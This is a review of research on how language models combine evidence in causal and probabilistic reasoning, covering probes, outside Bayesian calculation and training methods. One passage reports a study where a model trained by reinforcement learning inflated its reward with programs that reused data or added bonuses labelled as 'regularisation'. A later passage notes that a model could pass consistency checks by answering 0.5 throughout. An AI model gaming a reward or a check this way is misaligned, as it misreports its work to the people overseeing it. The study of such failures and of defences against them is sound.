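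Newer models have largely overcome this weakness. Potash's fault-diagnosis problems require reasoning from symptoms back to causes, and all seven current models solved them almost perfectly when the text gave every number. Developers can also train models directly on such calculations. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026) lists more than 66,000 training questions of 18 types, including conditional and counterfactual probabilities, in symbols, code and ordinary language. Such training could make a model very good at calculation without improving its ability to decide what matters in an unfamiliar story.

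### Correct links in a broken chain

*Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers about parts of a causal chain with their answers about the whole chain. The test was a puzzle about a party where a host hands out sweets. Xinyu is happy if she gets at least seven, Ara is happy if Xinyu is happy or he gets at least seven himself, and so on through eight guests. Xinyu's mood can affect Yasmin's only through Celine's and then Daphne's.

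The researchers measured the probability that one guest's mood decides another's, meaning that the second guest would be happy if the first were happy, and unhappy otherwise. They call this the *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS). Xinyu's mood decides Yasmin's only if every link in between holds, so

PNS(Xinyu, Yasmin) = PNS(Xinyu, Celine) × PNS(Celine, Daphne) × PNS(Daphne, Yasmin)

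If the three links had probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the probability for the whole chain would have to be their product, 0.36. The models only answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether Celine would be happy if Xinyu were happy regardless of the sweets, and the researchers estimated the probabilities from the answers.

With a chain of thought, on average more than 77 per cent of GPT-4o's estimates for individual stretches of the chain were within a tenth of the correct value. So were more than 95 per cent of the results when the researchers multiplied those estimates together. But when the questions went straight from Xinyu to Yasmin, none of its estimates were that close. Its written reasoning sometimes left out one of the people who affected a guest's mood, or stopped partway along the chain.

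Of the seven models, only o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, was both accurate and consistent. The other models, including several versions of Llama, got even the parts wrong. The study used only one puzzle, which the researchers chose to demonstrate their method, so it can't show how common this problem is. Still, GPT-4o clearly failed to combine the parts, and arithmetic errors can't explain this because the researchers did the arithmetic themselves.

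### Stories that contradict what a model knows

In BLInD and the party puzzle, knowledge of the world can't help much or get in the way. In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a story contradicts what a model has learned. In one story, a stressful job causes a woman to lose sleep, the lack of sleep makes her unusually cheerful, and her happiness improves her thinking. According to the story, the job leads to greater happiness, though stressful jobs usually don't.

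They generated about 2,500 similar stories from chains of events. As a check, some of the researchers tried to reconstruct the chains from 100 stories alone, and succeeded 98 per cent of the time. They then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B whether one event in a story causes another. They also asked each model to write out the whole causal graph, and read the answers off the graph themselves.

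The order in which a story mentioned events could mislead the models. One story mentions a charity fundraiser, then the wine tasting that made it possible, and then the art exhibition that had led to the wine tasting. GPT-4o did very well when stories mentioned causes before effects, but much worse when they mentioned effects first, especially in longer stories. Neither a chain of thought nor worked examples solved the problem. However, the graphs GPT-4o wrote were equally accurate for both orders, so its answers often contradicted its own graphs.

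To study the effect of remembered knowledge, the researchers also built stories from CauseNet, a collection of causal claims from the web. In some, a language model wrote the sentences ("generated" in the table), and in others the sentences came from real web pages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Story | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Read from the model's graph |
|---|---|---|---|
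| Generated, fits what the model knows | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Generated, contradicts it | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| Real sentences, fits what the model knows | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Real sentences, contradicts it | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

This is unusually direct evidence of where the error arises. The same model read the same story in every column, and its graph shows that it could work out what happened in the story. It therefore had the relevant information and made the mistake later, when it answered a question about two particular events. In another test on the first set of stories, GPT-4o received its own graph along with the story. For backward stories, the graph's advantage disappeared completely, and the model still followed the order of the sentences despite having the right structure.

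But the graph may have had an unfair advantage, because these stories describe chains and the researchers asked for a chain. In a chain, every event causes all the later ones, so a model that writes one can't indicate that a stressful job has no effect on happiness, as it could by answering no to a direct question. Graphs also didn't clearly improve results for stories in which one event has several causes or several effects, although models did only slightly worse on those stories to begin with.

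Some of the answers counted as wrong are also defensible. One chain from CauseNet leads from the erosion of a stream's banks to higher prices. A careful reader could accept every link and still hesitate to say that the erosion causes the higher prices, because linking true causal claims doesn't always produce another true one. This objection doesn't apply to the backward stories, whose chains needn't contradict anything the model knows.

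Yamin and colleagues also never gave a model its graph without the story. Doing so would have shown whether the story's wording caused the interference or the model had trouble using a graph at all.

### Answers that a model holds but doesn't give

A model might reach the right answer internally but output a different one. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) looked for such cases using 80 questions that contradict common sense, for instance by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. They tested open models from three developers, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths).

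They read the models' internal activity with a *probe*, a simple classifier. When a model reaches the end of a question, the activity in each layer is a long list of numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the total is high enough. Ding and Zhang set the weights using only questions that agree with common sense, then applied the same probe to the strange ones.

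For every model, the probe matched the answer supported by the text in at least 97 per cent of cases. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35 to 53 per cent of the time, and larger models did no better. A probe trained on shuffled answers did far worse, so the method can't extract arbitrary patterns equally well. Ding and Zhang conclude that a wrong answer doesn't prove a model lacks the relevant information.

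The answer format also made a big difference. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B was right 26 per cent of the time when asked whether one thing caused another, but 99 per cent when choosing between two arrows, one in each direction. Choosing an arrow may be easier, though. If the premise is that smoking prevents cancer, the arrow still runs from smoking to cancer, as common sense suggests, so a model can choose correctly without accepting the premise. A chain of thought raised Qwen's share of yes answers from 11 to 79 per cent, but the additional yeses weren't necessarily correct.

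### What a probe can and can't show

A probe can find information that the model itself never uses. The activity might reflect which of two things the question mentioned first, for example, and a probe could exploit that even if it had no influence on the model's answer. Ding and Zhang ran three tests of whether Qwen2.5-7B uses the information:

- **Erasing it.** They removed the pattern that distinguishes a question from its reverse, such as whether smoking causes cancer and whether cancer causes smoking. The difference between the model's responses to the two shrank by 96 per cent. Removing a random pattern had almost no effect.
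- **Adjusting it.** They strengthened or weakened the pattern while leaving everything else alone. The model's accuracy barely changed.
- **Replacing everything.** They took 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly and replaced all the activity in a late layer with activity from a matching common-sense question. The model then got 57 per cent of them right.

The first test shows that the model uses the pattern in some way, at least on the 30 common-sense pairs that Ding and Zhang tried. The second suggests that the pattern doesn't determine the answer by itself. The third is weak evidence. Activity so late in the network largely determines the next word, so copying it from another question is close to copying that question's answer, and a random yes or no would be right about half the time.

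What the probe detects is also uncertain. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the original questions partly confound causal direction with the form of the question. To show that the probe follows causal structure, they rely on a stricter set that distinguishes a direct cause from a shared cause and from mere correlation. The probe and Qwen2.5-14B's own answers were both always right on all six types of question in this set. The strictest controls therefore support the probe but don't show a gap between the information in the model and its answers.

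In one variation, the probe's accuracy fell to 8 per cent on a type of question it hadn't seen in training, while the model's answers were still all correct. A probe trained on one wording was right only about 67 per cent of the time on other wordings. When a probe disagrees with the model's answer, the probe may therefore be wrong.

Even if the probe is right, it detects only the direction of a stated relationship. It doesn't show that a model has combined several pieces of evidence into a sound probability that it then fails to report. Showing that would require a probe for something like an athlete's strength, tested on stories where one upset follows several wins.

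### Missing knowledge, failed combination or failed expression

Each of these faults should show up differently in an experiment. If a model lacks a fact, supplying that fact should fix the answer. If it combines facts badly, it should answer questions about the parts correctly but still get the situation as a whole wrong. If it has the right answer but fails to express it, letting it answer in another way should reveal it.

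By these standards, the evidence that models fail to combine what they know is strongest, at least for models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 extracted every number and dependency in BLInD and still got most of the answers wrong, and GPT-4o couldn't follow the whole chain at the party although it knew most of the links. GPT-4o also made errors on backward stories, where it could write the right graph but didn't apply it.

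Missing knowledge is a problem when a situation depends on exact rates. It is harder to show that a model has the right answer but fails to express it, because changing how the model answers often changes the question too, as with the choice between two arrows.

Llama-3.1-70B's mistake in the canoe story was probably also a failure to combine facts, unless the model assumed that strong rowers almost never slack. Nobody has checked this by telling the model how often rowers slack, or by asking it how often they do and comparing that rate with its other answers.

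Current models are less consistent on some problems when they have to choose the numbers themselves, and it is harder to tell whether the fault lies in knowing the facts or combining them. A model that takes "usually" to mean 70 per cent in one answer and 85 per cent in another has retrieved a reasonable figure both times. But it has failed to combine what it knows consistently, because it didn't use the same figure throughout, even if every calculation is correct.

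## Whether outside calculation or training repairs the fault

Testing a repair can help locate the fault. If a language model's own estimates give better answers when an outside method combines them, the estimates were good enough and the model was combining them badly. If the answers don't improve, either the model already combined its knowledge well or the estimates weren't good enough to produce better answers. A fair comparison has to account for the fact that an outside method usually asks the model dozens of questions, because averaging that many answers removes some random error by itself.

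An earlier paper, *ThinkSum* (2022), combined the outputs of GPT models outside the models and set records on ten difficult tasks from BIG-bench, a test collection. The systems below are closer to an MSA, because the language model also has to propose the variables.

### Reconciling a model's estimates

Xia, Lu and Eisner (2024), in *Let's Think Var-by-Var*, asked questions such as how much an Airbnb with at least two beds costs in Newark, New Jersey. Their method has four steps:

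1. The language model lists relevant variables, such as price, location, rating and number of beds, with the values each can take.
2. It picks pairs of variables that are related.
3. In separate prompts, it estimates how common each value is and how one variable in each pair depends on the other. It also answers the original question directly.
4. A computer finds the single set of probabilities that best fits all these estimates.

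The estimates usually conflict, so the last step minimises

−H(p) + Σ wᵢ × (bᵢ − pᵢ)²

Here bᵢ is one of the model's estimates, pᵢ is the matching probability in the final set, and wᵢ is the weight on that estimate. H(p) is the *entropy*, which is higher when probability is more evenly spread, so this term keeps the final set from favoring outcomes without support from the estimates.

Suppose the model estimates that 60 per cent of listings are whole homes, and that 50 per cent of whole homes and 20 per cent of other listings are expensive. These estimates imply that 38 per cent of all listings are expensive, but the model's direct estimate is 50 per cent. With equal weights and no entropy term, the best compromise is about 43 per cent, and the other three estimates each rise slightly. The final probabilities must be coherent because they all come from one distribution.

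They were not more accurate. Xia and colleagues compared the answers with real data, using total variation distance as the error:

| Data | Asked directly | Var-by-var |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb listings | 0.204 | 0.203 |
| American Time Use Survey | 0.094 | 0.099 |
| World Values Survey | 0.166 | 0.163 |

This was a fair comparison. Both methods used GPT-4o-mini, and the direct method averaged a similar number of answers.

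Xia and colleagues suspect that the questions were too easy. Their method can help only when a model doesn't know the answer but knows other things that together imply it. Their explanation is plausible, but some of the method's benefit may also have been hidden because the direct answer was one of the estimates that the computer had to fit. The direct answer often had so much influence that the researchers left it out of their later experiments. In those experiments, replacing some of the model's chosen variables with random ones made no clear difference, so the model's choices may not have been very useful.

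### Weighing factors with a formula

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, found a clearer benefit. One of their examples is deciding whether to build a charging station at a particular location. The language model first describes ten situations that would make each decision more likely and summarises them as a list of factors, such as how accessible the site is. It then labels each possible value of a factor as supporting the station, counting against it or neutral. These labels become starting probabilities of 75, 25 and 50 per cent.

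Next, the model rates 128 random combinations of values in words, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". A computer adjusts the starting probabilities until the following formula matches those ratings as closely as possible:

P(build | all factors) = (p₁ × p₂ × …) / (p₁ × p₂ × … + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …)

Each p is the probability of building given one factor alone. Two factors with p values of 0.75 and 0.6 give a combined probability of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82. When someone describes a real location, the language model only has to identify which factor values the description implies. If the description doesn't mention the second factor, and p would be 0.4 for that factor's other possible value, BIRD averages the results for both values and gets 0.74.

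The researchers tested this on 350 pairs of descriptions in which both favoured the same outcome. People had judged which description favoured it more strongly, or whether the two were equal. The table gives each method's F1 score for reproducing these judgments. F1 penalises both wrong answers and missed ones, and random guessing scores 0.33.

| Method, all with Llama-3.1-70B | F1 |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought, one description at a time | 0.31 |
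| Model sees both descriptions and picks one | 0.51 |
| BIRD, using only the share of factors that support the outcome | 0.53 |
| BIRD with the starting probabilities | 0.57 |
| BIRD with the adjusted probabilities | 0.59 |

Llama-3.1-70B, the model that did badly in the sports study, produced both the direct answers here and all of the judgments that went into BIRD. Its direct probabilities evidently didn't reflect all the information it had.

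Little of the improvement comes from sophisticated calculation, because just counting the supporting factors already scored 0.53. The main benefit seems to come from using one fixed list of factors for every description. The model could compare two descriptions fairly well when it saw both, but it couldn't put them on a common scale when it saw them separately. This resembles the finding that a model's probabilities become more coherent when it answers closely related questions together.

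BIRD's results warrant some caution because the test measures agreement with people rather than accuracy, and Feng and colleagues left out descriptions that BIRD couldn't match to any factor. The formula also treats the factors as independent. If "near a motorway" and "heavy traffic" each have a probability of 0.75, BIRD combines them into 0.90, even though they are nearly the same fact. When choosing only the more likely of two outcomes, BIRD beat chain-of-thought reasoning by about 1.5 percentage points on all three datasets with Llama 3.1, but did worse on two of the three with the older Llama 2.

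### Averaging many programs

Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, has a language model write entire probabilistic programs, and lets data decide how much each one counts. The user describes a problem in ordinary words and says what to predict. The language model writes hundreds of programs from that description. A computer discards those that don't run, does the inference in each of the others, and averages the results:

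P(answer | data) = Σ wᵢ × P(answer | data, program i)

The weight wᵢ is proportional to P(data | program i), the probability that program i gave to the data in advance, so a program that gave the data a low probability gets little weight.

In one problem, the task is to predict whether it will rain tomorrow from a record of the last 22 days: two wet, five dry, three wet, nine dry and three wet. The weather came in spells and the last three days were wet, which suggests rain, even though only eight of the 22 days were wet.

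A language model might write any of these three simple programs. The first treats every day as independent, with one unknown chance of rain. The second has one chance of rain after a wet day and a different chance after a dry day. The third has a single chance that the weather stays the same as the day before. Each program starts by treating every value of an unknown chance as equally likely.

If something with an unknown chance happens k times in n tries, the probability of that exact sequence is

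k! × (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

and the chance that it happens next time is (k + 1) / (n + 2). With independent days, k is 8 and n is 22, so the record has a probability of about 1 in 7.4 million and the chance of rain tomorrow is 9/24. In the record, rain followed five of the seven wet days that had a next day and two of the 14 dry days, and the weather stayed the same 17 times out of 21. The other two programs also need a probability for the first day, which is one half here.

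| Program | Probability of the record | Weight | Chance of rain tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent days | 1 in 7,354,710 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Different chances after wet and dry days | 1 in 458,640 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| One chance of staying the same | 1 in 263,340 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

The plain average of the three predictions is 0.61, and the weighted average is 0.73. The weights come from the record, so nobody had to decide in advance whether spells of weather matter.

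Domke had Llama-3.3-70B write 1,024 programs for this problem, and 960 of them ran. Their plain average was 0.57. The weighted average was 0.79, because one program that allowed for patterns over several days had most of the weight. (The paper gives the rate at which the weather stayed the same as 14 out of 21, which does not match the record it prints.)

Nobody knows whether 0.79 is right. Weighting clearly helped with one problem, estimating the amount of gold along a rod from 150 tests, but it had no obvious advantage over a plain average for political polls or city temperatures. Domke mainly compared weighting with that plain average, not with the language model's direct answer. The experiments therefore show that a computer can combine a model's ideas sensibly, but they don't show whether the model would have done worse by combining them itself.

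### Problems with the weights

The method can put far too much weight on one program. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Domke co-wrote, applied it to losses from wildfires, floods and hurricanes in American counties. For each type of disaster, a single program received at least 99.8 per cent of the weight. Such lopsided weighting would make sense if one of the programs were exactly right, but all of them were probably wrong in some way.

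Bhide and colleagues instead chose the weights that best predicted each county when they left it out of the data. This spread the weight over two or three programs, which represented the uncertainty more faithfully, but predictions for new counties were only about as accurate as before.

More surprisingly, Xu (2026) found in *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* that two mathematically identical programs can get different weights. Suppose a program has to generate a school's average test score. It can draw the score directly from a bell curve with a certain centre and width, or draw a number from a standard bell curve, multiply it by the width and add the centre. The two versions should have the same weight, but a computer usually can't calculate P(data | program) exactly. It calculates a lower limit, and how far this falls below the true value depends on how the program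 is written.

Following Domke's procedure, Xu found that one version could get 1.9 times the weight of the other on a textbook problem with eight schools, and 8.9 times on a problem with 64 groups. Which version gets written depends largely on the language model. Among 360 programs by six models, some models always used one version and others never used it.

An outside calculation can also be inconsistent, much like a language model that changes its answer when someone rewords the question. To address this, Xu generates other versions of each program, verifies that they are equivalent, and uses the best estimate among them.

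### Mistakes in the programs

In all these systems, the language model still decides what matters and how it matters, so moving the calculation outside the model may only move the fault into those decisions. In Domke's experiments, 94 per cent of the programs for the rain problem ran, but only 56 per cent of those for the polls problem and about 1 per cent of those for the gold problem did. These failures are at least obvious, and the computer can discard the programs that fail.

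*RefineStat* (Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic, 2025) describes mistakes that are harder to notice. A small language model may square a standard deviation where the program needs the standard deviation. If athletes' strengths should typically differ from the average by about 10 points, the program makes them differ by about 100. The program may still run, and its answers will be consistent with each other but badly wrong.

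RefineStat checks each statement of a program as the language model writes it, and has the language model write a new one if, for example, a probability could exceed 1. It then runs the program and applies seven tests, such as whether separate runs of the inference agree. If the program passes fewer than five, the language model rewrites some of its assumptions. On five datasets, language models with up to eight billion parameters used RefineStat to produce programs about as good as those from an earlier system that used two copies of GPT-4.

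These tests don't show whether the program includes everything that matters. A large dataset may expose a missing variable, because a program without it will predict the data badly, but a story with three match results usually won't. A program that left out Kay's shoulder injury could still pass every test.

Training models to write better programs has its own risk. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. The programs had to explain three yes-or-no results, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the program gave those results. Three yes-or-no results can turn out in eight ways. If a program assigns probabilities correctly, the eight probabilities add up to 1, so none can be above 1 and the reward can't be above zero.

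By the fifth step of each training run, the researchers had found a program whose probabilities didn't add up to 1. Some programs used the same data twice or added an arbitrary bonus to their own score, sometimes labelled as a legitimate technique such as "regularisation". A few reached the maximum reward of 20, which corresponds to a "probability" of about 485 million.

Most programs did not use such tricks. In one run, 64 of about 17,500 working programs received rewards above zero, and in the other, 42 of about 17,000 did. Among seven models without this training, fewer than 1 per cent of programs seemed to use such tricks. Neither the MSA nor Large Language Bayes trains its program writer this way, so the result doesn't undermine them, but it shows what could go wrong with an obvious way to improve them.

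Karwowski and colleagues also designed a restricted programming language that prevents the problem. A program must use each piece of data exactly once and can't add bonuses to its score. They proved that the probabilities such a program assigns to all possible data add up to 1, but this doesn't guarantee that the model is sensible. About 62 per cent of 1,163 existing models fitted a practical version of the language, either as written or after mechanical changes.

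### Training a model on programs' answers

Training can show whether a language model's weakness at combining evidence is permanent, while outside calculation can only show where the model is weak. If practice on one kind of problem makes a model better at combining evidence in unfamiliar kinds, the weakness isn't a fixed limit of language models. If the model improves only on problems built like the training ones, it may have just learned a procedure for solving those.

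Zhang and colleagues automatically produced the training data for their model, which matched people's judgments of sports stories as well as an MSA does. A language model wrote each story and its questions, a language model turned the story into a probabilistic program, and the program supplied the answers. This gave them 14,912 stories and 59,633 questions, split about equally among sports, healthcare and general subjects.

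They trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2-7B to reproduce each program's whole distribution of answers. Suppose a program gives a 30 per cent chance that an athlete ranks 60th out of 100, a 50 per cent chance of 61st and a 20 per cent chance of 62nd. The training pushes the model towards giving those same probabilities to the numbers 60, 61 and 62 when it answers. For each question, it minimises

−Σ pₖ × log qₖ

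where pₖ is the program's probability for the number k and qₖ is the model's. The sum is smallest when the two match. Training on the average alone (61 in this example) worked less well on nearly every measure, so the models seem to have learned something from the programs' uncertainty as well as from their best guesses.

A version trained only on sports stories also came closer to the programs' answers about healthcare. However, the sample healthcare story has the same structure as a sports tournament. Groups of patients "respond better" than other groups in a series of tests, each patient has a stable trait, and other things, such as missed meals, vary from test to test. The questions are where Taylor ranks among 100 patients and which group would do better next time. The trained skill evidently transfers to stories with different vocabulary, but this doesn't show that it transfers to those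 with a different causal graph.

Results on tests by other researchers say more about that. These are the scores for Llama-3-8B:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating real-world quantities (average error, lower is better) | 29.0 | 23.3 |
| Exam questions on many subjects (per cent correct) | 60.0 | 61.2 |
| Working out what an ambiguous word refers to (per cent correct) | 54.5 | 58.1 |
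| Recommending flights (per cent correct) | 37.8 | 39.3 |

The first result is a substantial gain, although it may reflect more sensible guesses about single quantities and not better integration of several facts.

The models also became less overconfident. On the exam questions, training reduced the average gap between Llama's confidence and its accuracy from 0.281 to 0.112. But a standard correction that rescales all of a model's confidence levels by a single number reduced the gap to 0.100 without the training, and to 0.069 when applied after it. Much of the improvement was therefore a general reduction in confidence, which doesn't require the ability to combine evidence, though the training did help somewhat beyond that.

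The flight questions come from a separate study of *Bayesian teaching* by Linlu Qiu and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2026). Qiu's team trained language models to imitate a hand-written Bayesian program that recommends flights. According to Zhang and colleagues, the models learned from the program's single recommendation in each round, and the skill carried over to other recommendation tasks with a similar structure.

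Training on the sports and healthcare stories improved Llama's score on flights by only 1.5 points. Each question has three options, so guessing would be right about a third of the time, and Llama did only slightly better than that both before and after training. Judging an athlete from match results and judging a traveller from their choices both require inferring something hidden from a few observations, so a model that had learned a general method of integration should have improved more.

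On this evidence, training can teach a model to combine evidence well within a family of similar problems, but hasn't yet taught it to do so in general. But the trained models were small and dated from 2024. A larger model might learn something more general from the same stories, or might have little left to learn from them.

Even the successful results don't show whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Zhang and colleagues measured how close the answers were to those of programs, people or an answer key, but not whether a trained model's estimate of an athlete's strength agreed with its prediction for that athlete's next match. The training might well improve this agreement, since the target answers for each story come from one program, and the improvement would be easy to check.

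### Training for consistency itself

Training a model on programs' answers works only as well as the programs do. An alternative is to reward the model for giving answers that are consistent with each other, which doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. Pres and colleagues argue for this approach in a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

The puzzle about two rowers shows how it could work. "A is faster" and "A slacked in the lost race" must have the same probability, but the guesser gave them 0.9 and 0.2. A simple penalty would be the square of the difference:

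(0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.49

Training would adjust the model to make this smaller. But as with other consistency checks, a model could pass by ignoring the races and answering 0.5 both times. It might also learn only the rules it trained on, just as adjusting forecasts to pass one consistency check didn't reliably help with others.

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made a more ambitious proposal called *Scientist AI*, which the research organisation LawZero is working on. The system would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. Its training objective would penalise inconsistent probabilities among competing explanations.

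In the rowing puzzle, the two explanations are that A is faster and that C is, and the correct odds are 16 to 1. Suppose a model agrees that the explanations start out equally likely and that the results are 16 times as probable under the first, but gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, or odds of 9 to 1. One possible penalty compares the odds it gave with the odds it should have given:

(ln 9 − ln 16)² = 0.33

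Answering 50 per cent to everything no longer works, because equal odds would bring an even larger penalty, 7.7. This kind of objective connects a model's conclusions to its own estimates of how well each explanation predicts the evidence. The objective still can't correct those estimates if they are wrong, for example about how often rowers slack.

Karwowski and colleagues mention Scientist AI as part of the motivation for their experiments on likelihood hacking. If such a system wrote its explanations as probabilistic programs and its training rewarded high scores, it could learn to inflate the scores. A restricted language would block the tricks the researchers found.

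Both ideas are still proposals, whereas training on programs' answers has produced measurable gains. For a convincing demonstration, researchers would train a model on one kind of situation, such as tournaments, and test it on another with a different causal graph, such as Potash's newspapers of unknown reliability. They would check the model's answers against each other and against the correct ones. If both coherence and accuracy improved, the model would have learned something general about integration, but if only coherence improved, it might just have learned to repeat its mistakes consistently.
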